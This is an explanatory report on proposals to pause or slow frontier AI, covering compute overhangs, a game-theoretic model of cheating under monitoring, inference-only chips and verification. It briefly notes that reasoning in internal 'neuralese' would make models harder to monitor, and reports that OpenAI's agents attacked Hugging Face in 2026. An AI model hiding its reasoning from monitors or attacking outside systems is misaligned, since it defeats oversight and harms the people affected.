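Under Plan A, governments would limit the growth of compute but still allow a great deal of growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a cap of fourfold growth a year and an American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The American limit is 250 times all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In a supplement to the plan, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

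These rules would not cover ordinary computers at first. If consumer chip production seemed likely to roughly double, the plan suggests introducing tradable production permits, redesigning the chips so they can't be used to train AI, or both, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### Why the plan lets compute grow

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the choice. Better algorithms would leak to secret projects, especially if companies had to publish them, but inspectors can watch chips and governments can guard them. If AI has to improve during a slowdown, the co-author would rather it improve through more chips.

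The co-author thinks AI has to improve during a pause. Making superintelligence safe might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, and capable AI systems could do much of that work sooner. Scientists may also learn little about stronger systems from research on weak ones.

Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The co-author calls this loss of efficiency a safety tax. Today, developers can monitor many models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, known as "neuralese," might be more efficient but harder to monitor. Governments could ban neuralese and let developers make up the lost performance with more chips.

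One Plan A co-author personally estimates a 95% chance of a great future with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with one enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. The plan's writers give governments a 5 to 20% chance of adopting something like it. Even if such a plan were adopted, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

### The overhang objection in 2023

The main objection to letting compute grow during a pause predates Plan A. In its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that reaching advanced AI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, partly because less unused compute would have accumulated. That September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum's debate. She warned that if chips and methods kept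 improving during a pause, developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended, leading to a "fast takeoff" in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable. She also expected a pause to confine safety research to models no better than GPT-4 and to push other research underground or abroad.

Supporters of a pause can reply that a ban on training removes one reason to buy chips, so fewer would accumulate. Governments could also raise the limit in steps. A jump after a pause would only bring developers to about where they would have been without one, so the added danger would come from the speed of the change.

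In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (late 2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts found no clear case of a technology that had paused and then jumped ahead in this way. This is some evidence against the objection, but few technologies offer a good test. A good test would need a key input that kept getting cheaper or more plentiful while a rule stopped people from using it.

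### When an overhang makes a pause harmful

An overhang can make a pause worse than no pause only if several conditions hold. Chips must keep accumulating, and their owners must be able to switch them to training. Compute must be what limits capabilities, since a developer short of data or ideas gains less from a bigger cluster. The restriction must end suddenly, either because governments lift it in one step or because someone breaks it. The harm from faster progress afterwards must also outweigh what safety researchers and regulators achieved during the pause.

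The first condition largely holds today, since construction continued through the lab pauses of 2026 and the same chips can both train and run models. A long pause might still discourage investors.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast compute grows. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI found for raw computing capacity, compute would grow 1.6-fold during a six-month pause and about 120-fold during a five-year pause. The overhang objection was therefore fairly weak against the 2023 letter, at least if the pause really ended after six months, but it is much stronger against a pause of several years.

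How suddenly a pause ends depends on politics. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years.

### Plan A's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson applies the overhang objection to Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research group Forethought. He calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

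Algorithms that had been published but were forbidden would add to the danger, because a country that broke the deal could start using them at once. Davidson also expects more companies and countries to get enough compute for a dangerous explosion. Each would then have a reason to cheat first, for fear that another might.

Plan A acknowledges that a breakdown of the deal could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. Its proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada, close to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own sites as it left so that the other could not seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves that roughly reflected the earlier balance of power. Each country's chips would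 also need regular "continue" messages from the other country to keep working.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking, but here the side that was cheated would have to attack. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between continuing to race and destroying American data centers, knowing that it would lose its own. It would probably also have to destroy factories and robots, because otherwise the cheater could rebuild quickly, and a few days of hesitation might be too long.

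The LessWrong reviewer questions whether a faster explosion is necessarily more dangerous, because knowledge of how to make AI safe should improve during the slowdown, and people and AI systems would have some influence over how fast they proceeded afterwards. This objection weakens Davidson's argument most if safety research makes good progress. If the research stalls, the world would come out of the slowdown with more compute and only slightly better knowledge of how to make AI safe.

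Davidson would freeze hardware at first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they found reliable ways to monitor them, but they would struggle to destroy valuable chips they had already allowed. He is unsure which approach is safer overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

### How Gan measures the response window

Gan considers two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and asks how long each would have to respond if the other cheated. One country is six months behind the other, which has just reached the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

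Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. The speed of research therefore doubles every year.

The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would catch up with a halted leader in:

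catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, the result is 12 months, twice the original six-month lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up, gives the same 12 months with *δ* = 0.106. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

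The follower needs 12 months to catch up only if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause. It has more chips every month, so it catches up in 8.61 months if it starts after one year and in 5.74 months if it starts after two. Comparing only the countries' best models would not reveal this change, because the capability gap stays the same while both comply.

### Why cooperation fails at month 18.9

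Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. He scores the outcome for each country as 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a response, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Inspectors have a certain chance of discovering a violation each month. If they discover it in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race worth 1.0. A shorter window needs more monitoring to make cheating unprofitable:

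monitoring needed = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ window = 0.383 ÷ window

The most monitoring either country will accept depends on what it gains from cooperating. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and each unit of monitoring lowers its payoff by 27, so the limit is 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 discoveries a month. Cooperation therefore fails when the window falls below 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

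| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Value of complying after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, complying is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would fund them.

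The agreement can also hold with fairly weak monitoring. On the first day, a 32% chance of discovering a violation in time is enough to make a country worse off on average if it cheats. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being discovered in time, which would worry a government that feared a single violation could be catastrophic.

### What moves the date

If monitoring cost half as much, the governments could afford twice as much of it and could cooperate with a window of only 3.45 months. The agreement would then last until month 31.8, when the 36-month pause in Gan's example has so little time left that the leader would restart before a cheater caught up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the governments would not reach an agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering cheating, the agreement ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and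 if it needs two months, the agreement ends in month 10.9.

The agreement could also commit both countries to the same amount of safety research and have inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. He applies the same cut to the 10% risk he assumed for cooperation, lowering it to 6.8%. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and monitoring is worth more. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5, and the catch-up time does not change.

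### Which inputs are assumed

Gan stresses that compute growth determines the direction of the result but the dates depend on inputs he chose. He had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and strategic control. He also assumed the monitoring cost of 27, the rate of compute growth and a fixed 12-month window for detecting cheating by the leader. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all its output.

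Whether a pause has a deadline depends on Gan's assumption that the follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the frozen leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches top-expert AI first, because the follower's own research is much slower. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to gain a military or cyber advantage.

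His results also depend on governments seeing less danger in a race than the AI Futures Project does. If they believed a race carried the scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught a cheater would rather wait than restart. Its threat to restart would become believable only after about six months, once safety research had made a race less dangerous. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

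### Equal rivals and slower growth in compute

A lead gives a country time to respond, so closely matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation could not start at the baseline monitoring cost.

If the two countries had equal capability, either would move ahead as soon as it cheated, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. In his model, cooperation would never work if a decisive lead took six months of full-speed progress. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if the lead took 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it took the model's full 18 months of development.

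The catch-up time shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped, Gan's equations imply that the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months for as long as the pause lasted, though he does not calculate this case himself. Partial control over growth can still have a large effect. The table applies his equations to a five-year pause and changes one or two inputs at a time. Gan calculated only the first two dates, and the others are approximate extensions of his example.

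| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None (compute doubles every 6 months) | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | about 37 |
| Same safety research and half-price monitoring | about 42 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | about 42 |
| Compute doubles every 18 months | about 65 |

### Gan's clock and Plan A's five years

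Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. By Gan's numbers, a pause that began in January 2035 would lose its support in the summer of 2036, more than three years before the planned restart. Cheaper monitoring and matched safety research would help, but not enough to sustain the pause for the full 60 months.

However, Gan's growth rate is much higher than Plan A's. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, compared with threefold to 32-fold under the rates in Plan A's supplement. In the middle of that range, compute would double every 18 months and cooperation would last until just after the pause ended. At the top of the range, cooperation would fail in the fourth year. The decision to slow chip growth after 2033 may therefore matter more to the pause than anything the inspectors do.

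Two features of the plan work in the other direction, because published algorithms and new data centers would bring China closer to the United States. Davidson considers this a serious drawback in itself. By 2040, China would have 20% of the world's compute, up from 8% before the deal, and the United States would have 35%, down from 80%. Gan's results for equal rivals may then be the better guide. If a 12-month lead were decisive and compute doubled every 18 months, his formula would give a deadline of about month 32, roughly halfway through the pause.

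Plan A also pauses at a higher level of capability than Gan's example, which stops when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan assumes that top-expert AI makes research ten times as fast with the same compute. His catch-up times cover only how long a cheater would need to reach the frozen frontier. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion from near that frontier to superintelligence would take weeks or days. A window of several months would offer little protection if a cheater already at the frontier could reach superintelligence in a week.

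Under Plan A, a country could respond to cheating by cutting off the cheater's chips or destroying its data centers, which might take days after a discovery, rather than the months needed to restart development. But the threat still has to be believable. In Gan's model, a leader that fears a race enough will not restart, and Davidson doubts that a government would give up most of its own economy to punish a rival. Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centers without human approval.

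## The proposal to make only chips that cannot train models

Plan A would let the stock of chips that can train models keep growing during a pause, and Davidson objects that this growth would make a breakdown more dangerous. In early October 2026, twenty-six researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired" pause in a working paper. It would stop the growth by having factories switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

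Under the proposal, the world would still get new chips for running existing models. MIRI's researchers did not want to lose that benefit by halting chip production altogether. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that the proposal is a template that governments could adapt. In the plan the paper studies, the United States and China stop frontier training for about ten years, and each agrees only if it can verify that the other has stopped.

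### What an inference-only chip can and cannot do

To answer a question, a chip first reads the whole prompt, which takes fast calculation. It then writes one token at a time, which mostly takes fast memory, because the chip must read the model's weights again for every token. Large models also need fast links to pool the memory of several chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* points out that Nvidia's chips provide all three, so the same chips work for both training and inference. Training also has to correct the weights and exchange results among all the chips at every step.

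Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could also make it run only approved models that had met safety standards. Neither a company nor an AI system could then use such chips to train a successor model efficiently.

The strictest version builds a single model into the chip. The HC1, made by the Toronto start-up Taalas, permanently stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second per user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but nobody had independently tested this. The chip draws about 200 watts and needs no high-bandwidth memory or liquid cooling. At eight billion parameters per chip, the largest Llama 3.1 model would need about 50 chips, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125.

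A built-in model is also hard to repair. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, from the Finnish trade press, says that nobody can correct, fine-tune or replace it without making a new chip. That is too strict for the HC1, which AI Central reports has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior. Regulators would have to decide whether to allow adapters, which would let a developer fix a dangerous flaw in an approved model but also improve it in ways the pause was meant to prevent.

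Earlier rules have separated training from inference less sharply. American export controls were meant to limit China's ability to train frontier models, but for a time they let Nvidia sell China the H20. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls the chip a significant gap in the controls because it is good at inference. The hardwired pause would allow chips that are good at inference, but it would exclude the H20 because that chip can still train models, though less efficiently.

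Chips that cannot train models can still contribute to training, because in reinforcement learning the model's attempts at each task are inference. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) says the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether companies use it to improve a model's performance for customers or as part of a training program inside the lab. A violator could use inference-only chips to generate and score training data, and update the weights on a smaller number of hidden ordinary chips. Chips with a built-in model would be less useful for this, since they could not run the new model as it changed. An approved model could also perform better during the pause if it used more compute on each answer.

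### Switching production and retiring old chips

The industry has already begun to make specialized inference hardware. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes a series of partnerships between December 2025 and July 2026 that split inference between two kinds of chip. Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference unit of the chip company Groq and now sells racks in which its own chips process the prompts and Groq's generate the answers. AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras. But the chips that process the prompts can also train models, and so can Cerebras's, so factories could not switch to chips that cannot train models just by making more of today's inference products.

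Few companies build models into chips, because a newer model soon makes the chip obsolete. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (also published in English by Mint) that a pause would remove this problem. If the best model stayed the best for ten years, a company could design a chip around it and sell the chip for most of that time.

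The new chips would take time to design and produce, and companies would keep using their old ones meanwhile. Governments would have to find and register the old chips, as under MIRI's treaty, and verify that nobody was using them to train models. As manufacturers produced more inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race.

Once the new designs were ready, factories would need nearly two years, at the rate Nvidia expects to ship chips in 2026, to replace the computing power of the roughly 43 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year. More efficient inference chips would shorten that time. Governments would probably have to monitor the old chips for at least several years.

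Mint suggests that some of the old chips could stay in use for longer in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would run declared, transparent work on them. These preserves would be among the few legal places to run training experiments, so a country planning to break the agreement would have a reason to put its best people there.

### How few suppliers each step has

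The plan depends on governments being able to control chip production. Most steps have only a few suppliers, as the table shows.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Making leading AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
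| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Refined rare earths | A few national sources | Mainly China |

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer. All leading AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML produces. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen and colleagues. PauseAI puts the price at $200 million. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, puts it at $400 million and compares tracking sales of that size with tracking $40,000 sales. A country that wanted to make its own machines would first have to develop the optics and lasers, and the post argues that governments could also monitor the suppliers and specialists in those fields.

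The Dutch government already requires export permits for these machines. PauseAI says the machines also have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways a pause button already exists.

Using that button would stop much more than AI. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, cites an estimate that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The rest went into phones, computers and other products. Inspectors at a processor factory would have to pick out AI chips from many others, while nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would be for AI.

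However, monitoring only memory would miss some chip designs. According to AI Central, Cerebras's chips can train models while keeping the weights in memory on the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor processor factories as well.

The supply chain also gives other countries less power over China than over most countries. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs components from abroad. China already makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone would have more than three times the computing power that probably trained Astra. The plan therefore depends on China letting inspectors into its factories.

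China would have some reason to agree, because a halt would keep it from falling further behind. IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. But a halt would lock in the American lead in chips already installed, so China might want to catch up before signing.

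### Could anyone hide a run larger than Astra's?

Fithian's main argument is about scale. OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Eichengreen and colleagues say that a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They accept that governments may never catch someone who trains a small model on one computer. But a country with a secret fleet of hundreds of thousands of chips would have to persuade the world for a long time that it was using them for something else, such as serving customers.

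If OpenAI used 100,000 GB200s, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, for five months at 40% utilization, the run would come to:

250,000 × 989 trillion × 12.96 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about two and a half times the estimate for Grok 4, so the buildout has made the next frontier training run harder to hide than GPT-4's, which needed only about 20 MW.

The possible size of a hidden fleet is less certain. Krueger writes that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian argues that AI chips would be hard to hide because they are expensive and leave records when companies make, sell and depreciate them. A business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. If governments missed 0.1% of the 43 million H100-equivalents, about 43,000 would stay hidden.

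Public data would fall far short of tracing 99.9% of the chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5% to remain untraced. Governments could trace more because they can demand sales and tax records, but smugglers have reasons to avoid such records. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* mentions illicit purchases by Chinese companies and limited visibility into who uses which hardware. Reaching 99.9% would depend on the Chinese government looking hard for chips that Chinese companies bought illegally. Krueger's claim matches the best case in Plan A's supplement, which estimates the share China could divert at 0.1 to 1.4%.

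Algorithmic progress would help the violator every year. The table shows how long hidden fleets would need to match Astra if the necessary compute fell threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. The smallest fleet is about the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The other two are roughly 0.1% and 1.4% of the 43 million.

| Years into the pause | Compute to match Astra (FLOP) | 10,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s | 600,000 H100s |
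|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 years | 2.6 years | 2 months |
| 1 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 years | 10 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 14 months | 3 months | 1 week |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 months | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks | 4 days | 6 hours |

At first the scale argument is strong against the two smaller fleets, but at this rate it would no longer hold within a few years. A violator would also want a model better than Astra, since Astra would probably remain in use as an approved model. Training a model that needed ten times Astra's compute at the start of the pause would take ten times as long as the table shows, which delays the problem by about two years.

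Some things would slow the violator. Training efficiency might improve much more slowly, because much of the research behind it consists of training experiments, most of which the agreement would stop. The hidden chips would wear out, and the violator could not legally replace them. The violator would also need compute for failed attempts as well as for the final run.

The proposal says the pause could last "a decade or more," depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose governments wanted 40,000 hidden chips to still need a full year, after a decade, to train a model that would take ten times Astra's compute today. By the same arithmetic, training efficiency could improve by no more than about 38% a year. If the hidden fleet were ten times as large, the limit would be about 10%. A ten-year pause is therefore possible only if it also slows research into training methods.

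A violator might also split the run across sites. Forty thousand H100s in five places would be 8,000 per site, too few for satellites to find reliably. *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their paper, adds that active concealment may raise the detection limit. For now, links between distant buildings are far slower than links inside one, which hinders the constant sharing of results that Stratechery describes. Better methods for training across sites would reduce this obstacle.

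The violator might not need a hidden building, because it could divert part of a registered fleet that appears to be serving customers. In a supplement to their plan for auditing how companies use compute, Larsen and Dean conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to cheat. If OpenAI ends 2026 with about 5 million H100-equivalents, 6% would be 300,000, more than Astra's run probably used. Inspectors of a hardwired pause would have a simpler task, since they would look for any large training run instead of measuring shares of research. They could also slow the links between groups of chips, as MIRI's treaty proposes. But in a very large fleet, even a small margin of error can leave enough chips for a frontier-sized run.

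### What the buildout adds to the cost

As with MIRI's treaty, every year of construction adds chips that governments would have to find and could miss. A hardwired pause would stop this growth immediately, which is its main advantage over Plan A. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because compute grows. If governments also retired the old chips, the compute available to a cheater would fall, and the window might lengthen.

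The buildout also gives owners more to lose, but they would keep most of their income at first because their existing chips could still run inference. For a while they might earn more, because factories would not yet be making enough replacements. The later phase-out would cost them more. At the 28% yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assume, retiring a chip after four years would cost its owner about 27% of the purchase price. With no newer general-purpose chips on the market, old ones might lose value more slowly, which would make the loss larger.

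The economic case for the proposal is that society could have most of the benefits of AI without further training. Companies would keep selling access to approved models, factories would keep making chips, and specialized hardware would make each answer cheaper. Krueger writes that the plan would work without "tanking the U.S. economy."

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), however, argues that investors are betting on speed and will not let companies slow down. It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year. Suppliers could perhaps fulfill some of these agreements with inference-only chips, but a contract for inference is worth less to a company whose investors expect a better model every few months.

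The developers of the approved models would also face no new competitors during the pause, and the authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Nvidia might be worse off. Stratechery attributes its lead in training to its supply of high-bandwidth memory and its fast links between chips, and a chip like the HC1 needs far less of both.

### Outside criticism

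Most objections so far have been to pauses in general. On October 8, days after the paper appeared, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky said a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop," according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The Democrat Ted Lieu agreed that slowing down was not an option. Holliday and Fithian partly agree with these objections. They study only a pause that both governments want, and Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest thing to get. He adds that severe cyberattacks could quickly change what politicians consider reasonable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early-October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

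Amodei's opposition is closer to the paper's subject, since he calls a pause infeasible as well as undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. A verified pause that included China would address the first reason but not the second, which is a disagreement about how dangerous the next models are.

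Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips only run permitted models, though she does not discuss the hardwired pause itself. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, such as a number of FLOP. This is harder to check, but it would let some training continue. If the world had built only chips that cannot train models, the decision would be difficult to reverse, because supervised training could not resume until large numbers of new training chips had been made. Supporters of the plan may want that delay.

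### Verification tools

The tools matter most during the first years, when most chips in use can still train models. Fithian says the tools will probably take some time to become reliable, but that weak tools are enough because inspectors only need to notice very large violations.

In one approach, recomputation, the operator records prompts and answers, and an inspector reruns a sample on trusted chips. If the results match, the monitored chips probably did the inference they were reported to have done. Inspectors must also account for chips that did unreported work. A reader of the LessWrong post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* asked whether recomputation would force a country to share its model weights with a rival. The reply was that this was a big downside, but that researchers were working on ways to keep part of the model private. Lui also mentions zero-knowledge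 proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks for methods that governments could use within about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is allowed. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor future agreements on AI. The paper is about chips that the United States exports, so other countries would still have to check the chips they make themselves.

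*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or enforce rules, and finds that engineers have examined few of the mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. The same is true of inference-only chips. The HC1 shows that a company can build a small model into silicon, but nobody has yet shown a chip that serves a frontier model cheaply and withstands a government's attempts to train on it.

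Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026) described the engineers working on verification as a small group. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments do not need to wait for them. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. That would make it much harder for a known developer to divert part of its fleet, but the inspectors would not find an undeclared fleet.

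## What supporters and critics of the 2023 letter argue now

Better verification tools will matter only if enough people want to use them. Campaigners who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, or thought it too weak, now want an open-ended ban on superintelligence. Some company heads who did not sign it now say AI development should slow down. Few of them mention data centers as the reason.

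### From six months to an open-ended ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute stopped using GPT-4 as its reference point and began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. In 2023 the institute objected to a race toward "ever-larger" models, but the new text does not mention size, compute or who would enforce the ban.

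The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* presented the prohibition as an alternative to slowing AI development, because the signatories still wanted controllable tools for fields such as health and energy. By June 2026, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, was again supporting a pause or slowdown, though only "in certain developmental pathways" (*Statement*, 2026). In September, the institute called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (*Media room*). Aguirre's stated reason was that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence," and he did not mention the growth of compute.

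PauseAI has moved toward controlling hardware. In September 2023 Nora Belrose complained that both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop software but not chip development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), written with Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a compute limit. Chips could enforce the limit by not running past a set number of FLOP or without a valid license. Governments would register chips, restrict production and make sellers check their customers. A panel of experts would revise the limit, for example when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute.

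Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster as examples of limits. The two are poorly matched, because a cluster at its limit, about 100,000 H100s, would exceed the training limit in three days at 40% utilization. Colossus was just below the cluster limit when it opened in 2024, and Colossus 2 is now at about 15 times that limit.

PauseAI sees the scale of frontier training as an advantage because it makes training runs hard to hide "at least in the near future." Al Ramiah and colleagues are more worried that the chance to act may disappear within a few years. But they base that deadline on a forecast that labs could reach dangerous capabilities in 2027 or 2028, so it depends mainly on progress in models rather than data-center construction.

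MIRI's leaders disagreed about the 2023 letter. Executive director Nate Soares appears on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories, but Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign. Yudkowsky instead called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty has the same aim and specifies the inspections, chip registers and deadlines needed to achieve it. The buildout is explicitly part of this argument, since MIRI's Peter Barnett lists the spread of chips among the developments that could make a treaty unworkable.

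### Company leaders who want to slow down but not stop

In April 2023 Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later he signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement required nothing specific of OpenAI, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) said it hardly contained more nuance than the first letter.

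Altman's position changed over the summer of 2026. In early June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally." He said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden," Axios reports.

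By September, Altman thought companies should not wait for legislation. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, he supported independent auditors, federal rules and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI now prepares a safety case before some large reinforcement-learning runs. Altman added that pacing does "not mean 'stopping'." His measures do not include a limit on compute, although OpenAI had suggested in February 2023 that leading developers might at some point agree to slow the growth of compute.

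Dario Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He now writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. He says the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He does not mention new data centers, although models that do research need chips to run on.

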